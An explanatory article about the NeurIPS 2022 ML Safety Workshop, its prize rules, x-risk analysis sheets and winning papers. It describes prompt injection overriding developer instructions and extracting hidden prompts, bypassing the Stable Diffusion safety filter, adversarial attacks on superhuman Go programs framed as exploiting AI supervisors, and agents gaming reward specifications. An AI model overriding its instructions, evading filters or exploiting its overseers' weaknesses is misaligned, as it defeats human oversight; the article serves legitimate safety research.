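# The NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop and Its $100,000 in Paper Prizes

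## What the workshop was and who ran it

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety was a one-day online event held on 9 December 2022 as part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit directed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, ran the workshop. Researchers submitted papers on how to make machine learning systems more reliable, easier to oversee and closer to what people want. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, some of it for papers that explained how the research bears on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI drives humanity extinct or permanently destroys its prospects. They wanted people in mainstream machine learning to think and write about that risk.

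### How a NeurIPS workshop works

Groups of researchers propose NeurIPS workshops, and a small team of workshop chairs chooses among the proposals. The 2022 chairs set out the timetable and rules in two posts. *NeurIPS 2022 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) invited proposals between 6 May and 3 June and set 3 July as the deadline for decisions. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) asked for up to three pages on the workshop and two on its organisers, including a list of speakers, an estimate of attendance and the names of the paper reviewers.

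Reviewers assessed each proposal in writing, and the chairs then chose the workshops through discussion rather than just adding up scores. They looked for a topical problem, good speakers, time for debate and a team with some experience. They also asked what would make a proposal "enticingly different" from the hundreds of workshops NeurIPS had already hosted, which gives organisers a reason to look for something their workshop would be the first to do.

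Once a workshop has a slot, it runs like a small conference. The organisers call for papers, authors submit them, a programme committee reviews them, and authors present the accepted ones as posters or talks. The papers are usually short, but lengths vary. The organisers of the *Virtual Workshop on Human-Centered AI Workshop at NeurIPS* wanted one or two pages, while the *Call for Papers* of another workshop that year allowed nine. Sedghi and colleagues wanted each paper to get three reviews and no reviewer to handle more than three papers. They barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshops and told them to stay out of decisions on submissions from their own institutions.

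A workshop paper carries less weight than a paper at the main conference, mostly because of the workshop format. The chairs described workshops as an informal venue for "work in progress" and told organisers to discourage authors from presenting finished work. A committee picked by the organisers reviews the papers quickly. The papers also don't appear in the conference's published proceedings, and the human-centred AI organisers told their authors that "NeurIPS do not publish workshop papers". Authors can therefore often submit the same work to a conference later. The workshop with the nine-page limit allowed this, and it also accepted papers under review at the main conference, on condition that authors withdrew them from the workshop if the main conference accepted them. A workshop's best paper award thus comes from a small committee rather than from NeurIPS itself, and the winning paper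 may be an early draft.

### CAIS, Hendrycks and the other organisers

NeurIPS's *Workshops* listing names five organisers: Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Song and Steinhardt were professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Carlini worked at Google and Krakovna at DeepMind, Google's sister company.

Hendrycks had recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley, with Song and Steinhardt as advisers, and had become the director of CAIS. Much of Hendrycks's standing came from ordinary machine learning research. The biographical note in *ML Safety*, the abstract of a talk by Hendrycks, lists the GELU, a mathematical function used in the neural networks of language models such as BERT and GPT. It also lists a baseline method for out-of-distribution detection, or recognising inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. CAIS was young,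 but the people behind the proposal were established figures in the field they hoped to influence. Their experience probably helped persuade the chairs, who judged organisers partly on it, and may have helped attract authors too.

The fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised the workshop alongside five other competitions offering cash prizes that autumn. The workshop's $100,000 was a mid-sized sum for the group, which included a $50,000 contest to detect hidden behaviour in neural networks and a $625,000 contest to forecast world events with machine learning.

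### The four areas of ML Safety

The organisers used "ML Safety" as an umbrella term for research in robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. These four categories come from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI. All but Schulman went on to organise the workshop.

Robustness means designing systems that stay reliable under attack or in highly unusual circumstances. The standard case is the adversarial example, in which an attacker changes an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong.

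Monitoring means detecting anomalies, malicious use and functions that nobody knew a model had. One problem in this area is detecting whether a network contains a Trojan, meaning that an attacker has trained it to behave normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. The organisers also included interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, under monitoring.

Alignment is the attempt to build models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even though people find those values hard to specify. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, described an example from a paper by David Krueger and colleagues, in which a household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could improve its predictions by waking the owner early, since a tired person is easier to predict. It would then score well on the task as written by doing something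 the owner wouldn't want.

Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce risks that arise from how people and institutions handle ML systems, for instance by defending computer networks against attack or giving officials better forecasts before they make a decision. The first version of *Unsolved problems in ML safety*, from 2021, called this area "External Safety". By the 2022 version (Hendrycks et al., 2022), it had the name that the workshop used.

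These definitions are broad enough that a paper on fooling image classifiers fits under robustness even if its author has never considered human extinction. That probably helped the organisers, because researchers could enter work they were already doing, and only the prize for discussing existential risk required more.

### Dates, format and speakers

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Deadline for workshop proposals |
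| 3 July | NeurIPS notifies the organisers of accepted workshops |
| 26 July | The organisers announce the ML Safety workshop and its prizes |
| 30 September | Authors' deadline for submissions |
| 20 October | Last day for workshops to notify authors |
| 9 December | The workshop |

Authors had a little over nine weeks between the announcement and the deadline. That was enough time to write up a project already under way or add a discussion of risk to an existing draft, but tight for starting something new. The organisers set their deadline eight days later than NeurIPS suggested, and because the conference refused to move the October date, reviewers had at most twenty days.

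The workshop took place on 9 December 2022. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, a notice about a winning paper by members of its computer science department, gives this date, but NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022), a recording on the video platform SlidesLive, is dated 2 December. Sedghi and colleagues set aside 2 and 3 December for in-person workshops and 9 December for virtual ones, and the ML Safety workshop was virtual. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, an issue of a weekly newsletter for week 49 of 2022, also described the workshop as "happening today" and not yet started. Week 49 ran from 5 to 11 December, which rules out the 2nd. It is unclear why SlidesLive shows the earlier date, though the platform may have put one date on a whole batch of workshop recordings.

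A virtual workshop could have up to seven hours of content, and speakers had to record their talks in advance. This one had morning and afternoon poster sessions and a panel that the conference called a "Live Panel Discussion with the Invited Speakers". The panellists were Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh. Going by the session's title, all three were invited speakers, though others may have given talks without joining the panel.

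Sadigh gave a talk on robotics, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022). Sharon Li, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked on models that behave reliably when they meet unfamiliar data. According to her biography in *Challenges and Opportunities in Out-of-distribution Detection*, she had led workshops on uncertainty and robustness at ICML, another of the field's main conferences, in 2019 and 2020. Bo Li co-organised two other NeurIPS workshops that year, both on trustworthy machine learning. The panel came from established academic research on reliability, alignment and security.

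Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022), in *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, invited conference participants interested in ML safety to an informal meetup in a room at the venue. Despite its similar name, the meetup was not part of the workshop.

### Was it the first of its kind?

In their announcement, the organisers wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference had emphasised existential risk and discussed it explicitly. Workshop organisers often claim to be first. In the same NeurIPS listing, one team called its event the first workshop on machine learning for tables, and another described a "first attempt" to bring together researchers on security, privacy, fairness and several other subjects. A year earlier, the organisers of a workshop on security and safety at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which ranks alongside NeurIPS,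 had promised "first attempts" at joining two communities, according to ICLR's published description.

The claim about existential risk is more carefully worded than most of these. It is qualified by the organisers' knowledge, the standing of the conference, and the word "explicitly", and it depends heavily on the last two.

The closest precedent is the Safe ML workshop at ICLR in 2019, which Krakovna also helped to organise. She reported that one of its main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people came. The panel discussed whether solutions to today's problems would carry over to more advanced systems, with a warning that some might not. The 2022 organisers would ask authors to write about a similar question. But long-term questions took up a small part of the 2019 programme. Of 35 accepted papers, 5 dealt with long-term safety or value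 alignment and 14 with adversarial examples. In her report, Krakovna uses the milder term "long-term safety" throughout and never mentions existential risk.

Other precedents took place at general AI conferences. SafeAI was a workshop at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and its 2022 edition was held online on 28 February and 1 March. SafeAI's *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022) lists among the organisers Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The call for papers invited work on artificial general intelligence, on "reward hacking" (a system scoring well without doing what its designers wanted) and on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily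 check. These topics all come up often in arguments about existential risk. The programme leaned towards engineering, however. The first keynote in SafeAI's *Program* (2022) was about how to tell whether a neural network has been tested enough.

A sister workshop, AISafety, met at the joint international and European AI conference in Vienna on 24 and 25 July 2022, ending the day before the NeurIPS announcement. In their call, the AISafety organisers asked how a system's capability and generality affect its risk. Neither workshop strictly contradicts the NeurIPS organisers' claim to be first, because they had written "ML conference", while AAAI and the Vienna conference cover AI as a whole. But the distinction is weak, since many of the same researchers publish at both kinds of venue.

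The word "explicitly" is also questionable, because the organisers' description of the ML Safety workshop on the NeurIPS site didn't mention existential risk. It said that "long-term and long-tail safety risks" would grow in importance, which was not much bolder than the description of Safe ML three years earlier. The explicit language was in the announcement and the prize terms.

The narrow claim is plausible, and none of these earlier workshops refutes it, but fully testing it would require checking every safety workshop ever held at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A broader claim, that nobody had brought long-term AI safety to a top machine learning conference before, would be false, because Krakovna's own 2019 workshop had done so.

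## How the prize money was divided and what authors had to do

The organisers thought that discussion of existential risk distinguished their workshop, and they offered half of the $100,000 for x-risk analyses. An x-risk analysis is a written account, usually an appendix, of how a paper's research could raise or lower existential risk from AI. The other $50,000 was for best paper awards, which rewarded the quality of the research.

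The prizes were large for a workshop. In their *Call for Papers*, the organisers of another machine learning workshop, held on 3 December 2022, offered $500 for the best paper and $200 each for two runners-up. That total of $900 was less than 1% of the ML Safety pool.

It is unclear how much a single author could win. When the organisers advertised the prizes, they didn't say how many winners there would be, how large each prize would be, or whether one paper could win from both halves. The University of Oxford's notice of one best paper award doesn't give the amount either.

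### The condition on the second half

In July the organisers promised the second $50,000 to researchers who "adequately" explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Each explanation had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies to reduce it. The organisers didn't define "adequately" or ask for a particular format.

The ML Safety Newsletter advertised the prizes in looser terms before the September deadline. It offered them for papers discussing how their research relates to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI", and it left out the condition about existing arguments. A catastrophe can kill millions of people without ending humanity's prospects, so a paper on AI-assisted attacks on power grids, for example, fits these terms more easily than the July ones. CAIS may have used the milder phrase because it wrote the newsletter for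 the wider machine learning community.

Under the July terms, an author could in principle have won with a careful argument that the work had little bearing on existential risk, or even increased it. The newsletter's terms presuppose that the work reduces the risk. It is unclear which version the judges applied.

### What an x-risk analysis contains

The prize shared its name with a guide that Hendrycks had co-written the month before, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to replace imprecise discussion of existential risk with methods from industrial safety. The announcement didn't require entrants to follow the guide, but the guide is the best evidence of what the organisers had in mind. It has three parts and an appendix containing a questionnaire.

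The first part covers how engineers analyse risk in any dangerous system. Its central formula is Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical plant can cut the risk from leaks by using safer chemicals (less hazard), building far from towns (less exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika match the areas of ML Safety to these terms. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, alignment reduces the hazard in the model itself, and systemic safety can reduce all three.

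They then divide the risk by the ability to cope with an accident. If people could not recover from losing control of a very capable system, that ability would be zero and the risk would have no limit. They therefore treat existential risks differently from ordinary ones, for which some level of reliability is good enough. They measure reliability in "nines." A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely.

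Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, so a paper shouldn't need a direct link to a particular disaster. Researchers can instead point to "diffuse" factors, such as a better safety culture, cheaper safety features or weaker pressure to cut corners. That is reasonable as safety engineering, but it also lets almost any paper in the field claim some benefit, which widens the range of researchers who could plausibly enter.

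The second part is about how research done now can affect future AI systems. Researchers can create benchmarks that draw others to a problem, build safety in early, make attacks more expensive, or have tested methods ready for a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also advise researchers to choose problems that are important, neglected and tractable.

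The third part deals with the balance between safety and general capabilities, and it is the most distinctive.

### The test of safety against capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and decision-making. A more capable model may avoid some mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. So a method that raises a safety score by making the model more capable in general has a mixed effect on risk. They call the unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality".

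In their test, a researcher measures how much a method improves a safety metric, such as the detection of unusual inputs, and then measures its effect on standard measures of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. The work passes if it improves safety more than general progress would have. A stricter version requires almost no effect on capabilities.

Anomaly detection shows why the second step is necessary. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so a researcher could report a safety gain just by improving accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection without improving accuracy, and those methods pass. They are more doubtful about training language models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models. They also split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty,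 and advise safety researchers not to work on accuracy.

Some researchers would object that they can't study long-term safety problems without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities. This reply is fair for the field as a whole, but less so for a researcher whose problem appears only in stronger models. Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of a safety-capabilities "ratio" without specifying how much safety would justify a given gain in capability, and a method can pass or fail their test depending on which metrics the researcher picks.

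Later work applied the same concern to whole benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) correlates models' safety scores with their general capabilities to check for "safetywashing", which means passing off general progress as safety progress. One test, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), measures knowledge useful for making weapons, and a model that knows more gets a lower safety score. On the biosecurity questions, the correlation with capabilities was −87.5%, so more capable models tended to score worse, and building a smarter model would not by itself improve the score.

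### The fifteen questions

The questionnaire, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call an x-risk sheet, turns the guide into a form for authors to fill in. Seven questions need a written answer and eight have a box to tick. A tick generally indicates a weakness, though Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer determines whether the work matters.

| No. | Form | What the author considers | Reason for the question |
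|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written | How the work should reduce existential risk | Sets out the overall case |
| 2 | Written | Hazards or failures it affects directly | Covers direct causes |
| 3 | Written | Contributing factors it affects | Covers indirect causes |
| 4 | Written | A future in which it prevents sudden, large-scale loss of life, or is otherwise very useful | Separates preventing catastrophe from other benefits |
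| 5 | Tick | Whether the results are fragile | Fragile results are less likely to shape AI |
| 6 | Tick | Whether it is implausible that a system could far outperform people at the task | Human-level AI may make such work redundant |
| 7 | Tick | Whether the method relies on handcrafted features, experts or human reliability | People make mistakes, and handcrafted methods tend to lose out |
| 8 | Tick | Whether the method costs capability or economic value | Competing companies may refuse to use it |
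| 9 | Written | How it helps safety more than capabilities | Makes the case on balance |
| 10 | Written | How it could speed up capabilities or existential risks | Makes authors look for drawbacks |
| 11 | Tick | Whether it advances ordinary capabilities tasks | Points to an externality |
| 12 | Tick | Whether it helps general goals such as prediction or planning | Points to an externality |
| 13 | Tick | Whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | Suggests a link to general intelligence |
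| 14 | Tick | Whether safety improves along with, or because of, other AI progress | Points to an externality |
| 15 | Written | Anything left to clarify | Ties up loose ends |

The same trait can help a paper on one of questions 8 and 9 and hurt it on the other. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known 2018 paper on adversarial training, which makes a classifier more robust by attacking it while it learns. The method lowers accuracy on normal images and makes training more expensive. It is therefore easy to argue that the method favours safety over capabilities, but it also gets a tick for competitive pressure, since most companies would rather not accept these drawbacks.

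### A worked example: forecasting world events

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) has a complete sheet in its appendix. The paper introduced Autocast, a benchmark of 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments, which was used in the $625,000 forecasting contest. The paper came from the same circle of researchers as the template and wasn't entered in the workshop's competition, so it shows how people who believed in the sheet used it.

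For the first question, the team answered that better forecasts could improve political leaders' decisions while AI is changing society quickly. They named two direct threats, which were "eroded epistemics" (a decline in people's ability to reason about what is true) and highly persuasive or manipulative AI systems. They also named an indirect benefit, a lower risk of conflict and so less pressure to turn AI into a weapon. For the fourth question, they described leaders using forecasts to avoid a moment that could start a large war.

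The team left questions 5 to 8 unticked. It explained that the system needs only the outcomes of the events, and that the aim is to forecast without people. This addressed a possible concern about human reliability, since the training data includes forecasts made by people.

In its answers on capabilities, the team called the relation between forecasting and general capabilities "currently unclear". They defended the work by arguing that forecasting is partly a specific skill, since IQ predicts it only weakly among the most able people. But they also quoted the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that "prediction is the essence of intelligence", and they ticked question 12 because the work helps research on general prediction. They wrote that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if gains in capability proved hard to avoid.

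Under the last question, they listed further dangers. Forecasting improves estimates for questions people have already thought to ask, but the worst risks may be ones nobody has considered. No tournament can properly test forecasts of extremely unlikely events. A leader who sees a 3% chance of disaster may treat it as zero or put off a decision while waiting for a better forecast.

This document is more candid than a typical statement of a paper's benefits. Its weak point is the argument that the work would reduce existential risk because better forecasts would lead to better decisions, then to fewer wars, and finally to less dangerous uses of AI. The experiments test only how well models forecast. Larger models forecast better, which suggests that general progress would raise benchmark scores anyway. The team didn't say how large a gain in capability would make them stop.

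### What the money encouraged

The case for paying authors to write such appendices is that someone with a finished paper can answer the questions in a few pages, mostly without new experiments. To answer them properly, the author has to learn what people mean by an AI system that seeks power or games its objective, and in question 10 the author has to argue against the project. A researcher who had never taken existential risk seriously might do this reading for a chance at part of $50,000. The appendix then stays with the paper, where colleagues can read it and copy the practice. Hendrycks and Mazeika think that changing a field's habits in this way is itself a way to reduce risk.

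An author can write the appendix for the money without changing anything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples show how easy this is. Three of their five completed sheets are thoughtful analyses of other researchers' papers, published between 2018 and 2021, before the template existed. An entrant with a finished draft in September 2022 could have done the same by picking a suitable danger from the guide's long list and building a story around it. Judges can't check whether such a story will come true, only whether it is well informed.

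The condition about existing arguments helped against the laziest entries and probably got some people to read them. It seems less likely that the prize changed what many of them worked on, because authors had only nine weeks and a single round of prizes gives little reason to choose a different project for the following year. CAIS later offered its own guess about this. A regular prize might have had more effect.

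The format did outlast the workshop. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes an x-risk sheet based on Hendrycks and Mazeika's framework, with answers about the use of language models to develop biological and cyber weapons. But that research was about preventing catastrophic misuse from the start, so the sheet explained the choice of topic and didn't change it.

### Who paid

Some of the money may have come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI. It recommended a $1,433,000 grant to CAIS for a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness and "prizes for safety-related competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference". Good Ventures' record of the grant, *Center for AI Safety* (2023), gives the award date as February 2023, two months after the ML Safety workshop.

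This wording does not show how much of the grant, if any, went to the workshop's paper prizes. The full $100,000 would have been about 7% of the grant, but neither funder gives a breakdown. "Competitions" could mean the paper prizes, a contest NeurIPS also hosted that year to detect hidden behaviour in neural networks, or both. The grant's late date doesn't rule out the paper prizes, because its text explicitly covers prizes at a conference that had already taken place.

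## The papers that won and the papers around them

The workshop accepted more than a hundred papers, and ten of them won best paper awards. Both numbers come from *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, a promotional essay by AE Studio, a software and data science company that had one of the ten winning papers. AE Studio wanted the award to sound impressive, so it probably didn't invent figures that mean nearly one in ten accepted papers won. It wrote that other winning papers came from MIT, Oxford, DeepMind and Berkeley, and named the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the winners.

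Five of the ten winners are known, all through reports by their authors or people close to them. The University of Oxford announced the award for *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate. The Algorithmic Alignment Group, a lab at MIT, marks *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, by Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, as a best paper in its publication list. Rando's personal web page lists the same award for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, by Rando, Paleka and colleagues. AE Studio's winner was *Ignore Previous Prompt*, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro. The fifth is *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues. The designer of the team's poster reported its award in a blog post, *Go Attack* (2022).

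These reports are consistent. Russell, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote the Go paper, and the MIT and Oxford papers match other institutions on AE Studio's list. None of the five identified papers is from DeepMind, so the DeepMind winner is among the five still unidentified. No official list of winners has turned up.

Four of the five known winners are about attacks on AI systems. The other winners may be more varied, since AE Studio wrote that it won in the "adversarial robustness" category, which suggests that the organisers grouped the awards by topic. Attacks were also a popular subject in the field, as they had been at Krakovna's 2019 workshop.

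The x-risk analysis awards are even harder to trace. The only known winner is the Go paper, which won one as well as its best paper award, according to *Go Attack*. One paper could therefore win from both halves of the prize money, which the announcement had left unclear. The blog post is dated 1 December 2022, eight days before the workshop, but it includes results from a later version of the research, so the designer must have edited it afterwards. No list of the other winners has turned up either, and their number is unclear.

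No winner's account includes an amount either. If the organisers split the $50,000 for best papers equally, each paper received $5,000, but they may have paid unequal shares.

### The Oxford paper on side effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers decide what earns reward, and they tend to leave things out. For example, a robot rewarded only for delivering a box has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) relates this to the "frame problem", the old AI problem of describing everything an action does and doesn't change. An action can have too many effects for anyone to list and penalise all the bad ones.

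A common response is to penalise change in general. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) covers penalties of this form:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, b)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down. The term d is the distance between the current state and a baseline state b, and λ is the weight on that distance. The baseline might be the state the agent started in, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

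This formula penalizes the agent at every step. A robot that moves a chair out of its way for ten steps and then puts it back is penalized ten times, even though the room ends up as it was. Griffin and colleagues studied what they call distance-impact penalties and proved that their size depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment, so a robot can make a temporary mess without being penalized if it cleans up.

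A simple penalty with this property charges the agent only for the change in distance from the starting state s₀:

penalty at step t = λ · [d(sₜ₊₁, s₀) − d(sₜ, s₀)]

The robot loses λ of reward when it moves the chair and regains it when it puts the chair back. Over a whole task, the intermediate distances cancel and the total penalty is λ · d(s_T, s₀), where s_T is the final state. The same cancellation appears in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent's learning, and Griffin and colleagues extended results from that area. Such shaping rewards normally leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged because the designer sets the final term to zero, but a side-effect penalty has to keep that term because it measures lasting damage.

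Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while a detour takes six steps and avoids it. The robot can also stay where it is and score 0. Let d be the number of objects that end up changed. Delivering the box changes one object, and breaking the vase changes another.

| Weight λ | Direct route: 6 − 2λ | Detour: 4 − λ | Stay put | What the robot does |
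|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The penalty works for any λ between 2 and 4. Below that range it is too small to stop the robot from breaking the vase, and above it the robot won't move the box, because the penalty also applies to the change the designer wanted. Griffin and colleagues analysed this sensitivity in general. They proved the exact conditions under which a badly chosen penalty still leads to the best behaviour, and set limits on how far the behaviour can fall short otherwise. These results are useful because a designer will rarely know the right penalty in advance.

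The penalty also works with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without building a model of the world. Some alternatives are harder to use. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) requires an agent to estimate both a baseline, which depends on what would have happened if it had not acted, and how many states it can no longer reach.

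Griffin and colleagues tested their penalties in several grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. The agents completed their tasks while avoiding side effects, so the idea can work when the world is small and the designer can write down a sensible distance between states. The results are little evidence that it would work in a kitchen or an office, where someone has to decide whether a moved cup counts as much as a broken one. That decision brings back much of the original difficulty. The paper's abstract calls the penalty "general-purpose", but the University of Oxford notice describes the distance measures as "bespoke", which suggests that the method still needs some tailoring.

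Earlier experiments in a richer environment were less encouraging. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a simple impact penalty on agents that build and remove patterns in a changing grid. The penalty almost always made the agents worse at their tasks, and no single weight was clearly best. On one difficult task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agents from finding the exit, without making them any safer. The following year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* had more success with a penalty on changes in an agent's ability to pursue a randomly generated goal, which avoided many side effects with modest overhead. So the trade-off between task performance and side effects depends a lot on the penalty, and the Oxford penalty would need a similar test.

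Other objections apply in any environment. Krakovna and colleagues showed that an agent penalised for departures from the starting state has an incentive to stop other people from changing things. In an example on the Future of Life Institute website, an agent that tries to keep everything reversible would prevent people from eating food. The simple penalty in the vase example has the same flaw, because a meal changes the distance from the starting state whoever eats it. This penalty can also encourage an agent to undo its own work. If the robot lost few points per step, it could collect its 10 points and then carry the box back to recover the penalty. A penalty on the final state also does not count harm that has disappeared by the end, such as an injury that heals.

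Griffin went on to a doctoral project on reward design. The funder's description, UKRI's *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, includes a plan to build on the Oxford group's research into impact penalties. The project is based on the assumption that agents will become very good at whatever earns them reward, and is meant to find which rewards would then produce the right behaviour.

### Four papers on attacks

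The Go paper has the most striking result of the known winners. Wang and colleagues tested whether a program that plays as well as the best human professionals could still have an exploitable weakness. They froze KataGo, the strongest open Go program, so that it could not learn, and trained a second program, the adversary, specifically to beat it. The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search, or looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to be close to superhuman.

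The adversary was a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it easily. Wang and colleagues concluded that systems which normally play better than people can still be less robust than people. The 2022 version was open to a reasonable objection, because the adversary mostly won by luring KataGo into ending the game too early under a scoring rule used for computer Go. Human players would have scored many of those games for KataGo. The team later found an attack without this problem, which led KataGo into serious blunders. By then, according to *Go Attack*, the adversary was winning over 97% of games against a KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and the attack also worked on other strong Go programs. The workshop's judges rewarded a weaker result than the one people now associate with the paper, though the later work supported the paper's main conclusion.

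Its x-risk award also makes sense, because many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to supervise another. If the supervisor performs very well on average but has a hidden weakness, the system it supervises could learn to exploit that weakness, much as the adversary did with KataGo.

Perez and Ribeiro asked a similar question about language models in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. A developer can build an application on a model such as GPT-3 by writing instructions in plain English and adding whatever the user types. Perez and Ribeiro built a framework to test such applications against hostile users, and found that simple user text could override the developer's instructions, making the application abandon its task or reveal instructions meant to stay hidden. AE Studio stressed that attackers needed little technical skill. The experiments used GPT-3 and its variants, and their success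 rates don't carry over to current models, but the weakness is broader because a model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text together. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that frontier models were still open to jailbreaking, in which users get a model to break its safety rules, and that defences lagged behind. Jailbreaking is a related weakness, so developers probably haven't solved the problem of users overriding their instructions either.

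Rando and colleagues studied the filter released with Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, to block explicit images. The model's developers had documented the filter poorly and obscured how it worked. The team reverse-engineered it and found that it checked images against 17 concepts. It targeted sexual content and ignored violence and other disturbing material, and users could easily get around it even for sexual content. Because Stable Diffusion was open-source, anyone running it on their own computer could also remove the filter. The findings mattered most to developers who had built the model into their products and assumed that the filter covered more than it did.

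Casper and colleagues used attacks to find out what a model has learned. Ordinary adversarial examples make invisible changes to an image, which reveal that a classifier is fragile without explaining what confuses it. Copy/paste attacks, which paste one natural image onto another, are easier to interpret. In a well-known earlier case, researchers pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, and a classifier labelled the result a great white shark. People had found such cases largely by hand until Casper and colleagues automated the search with SNAFUE, a method that compares the classifier's internal representations of natural images with those of artificial attack patterns and picks out natural images likely to have the same effect.

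The team tried SNAFUE on a classifier trained on ImageNet and found hundreds of weaknesses that a person could describe in a few words. The method can only find confusions that its collection of images contains, so finding none wouldn't prove that a classifier is safe. The Algorithmic Alignment Group continued this research with a paper at the main NeurIPS conference in 2023 on similar tools for finding flaws, and a 2024 report on a competition to interpret image classifiers. The workshop paper was an early step in a longer project, as the NeurIPS chairs had intended workshop papers to be.

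### Other accepted papers

The rest of the programme ranged from malware detection to a model of how countries, companies and individuals might each set rules for the same AI system. None of the four papers below is recorded as a winner, but the record is incomplete, so any of them could have won.

One paper was about debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides between them. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested this with difficult reading comprehension questions, giving some judges arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by a round of counter-arguments. Judges did about as well without the arguments as with them. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, with judges who could not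 read the passage, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. The two experiments gave judges different information, so the second doesn't overturn the first, but it does show that the 2022 result doesn't apply to debate in general.

Skalse and Abate, who also worked on the prize-winning Oxford side-effects paper, argued against the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. One of their counterexamples is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. They called such goals "modal tasks" because they concern what could happen, even if the agent never goes back, whereas rewards depend on what does happen. The argument bears on the side-effects paper because staying able to undo one's actions is a natural way to avoid side effects, and they argued that ordinary rewards can't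 fully express it. Their extended version, published in 2023, also covered agents with several competing objectives and agents that care about risk.

A third paper was an early success for interpretability. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit, a group of components that together do this, including "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the answer. Other researchers later used this circuit to test software that searches for circuits automatically. It was a convenient test because the circuit had already been worked out by hand, though the task is far simpler than most of what a language model does.

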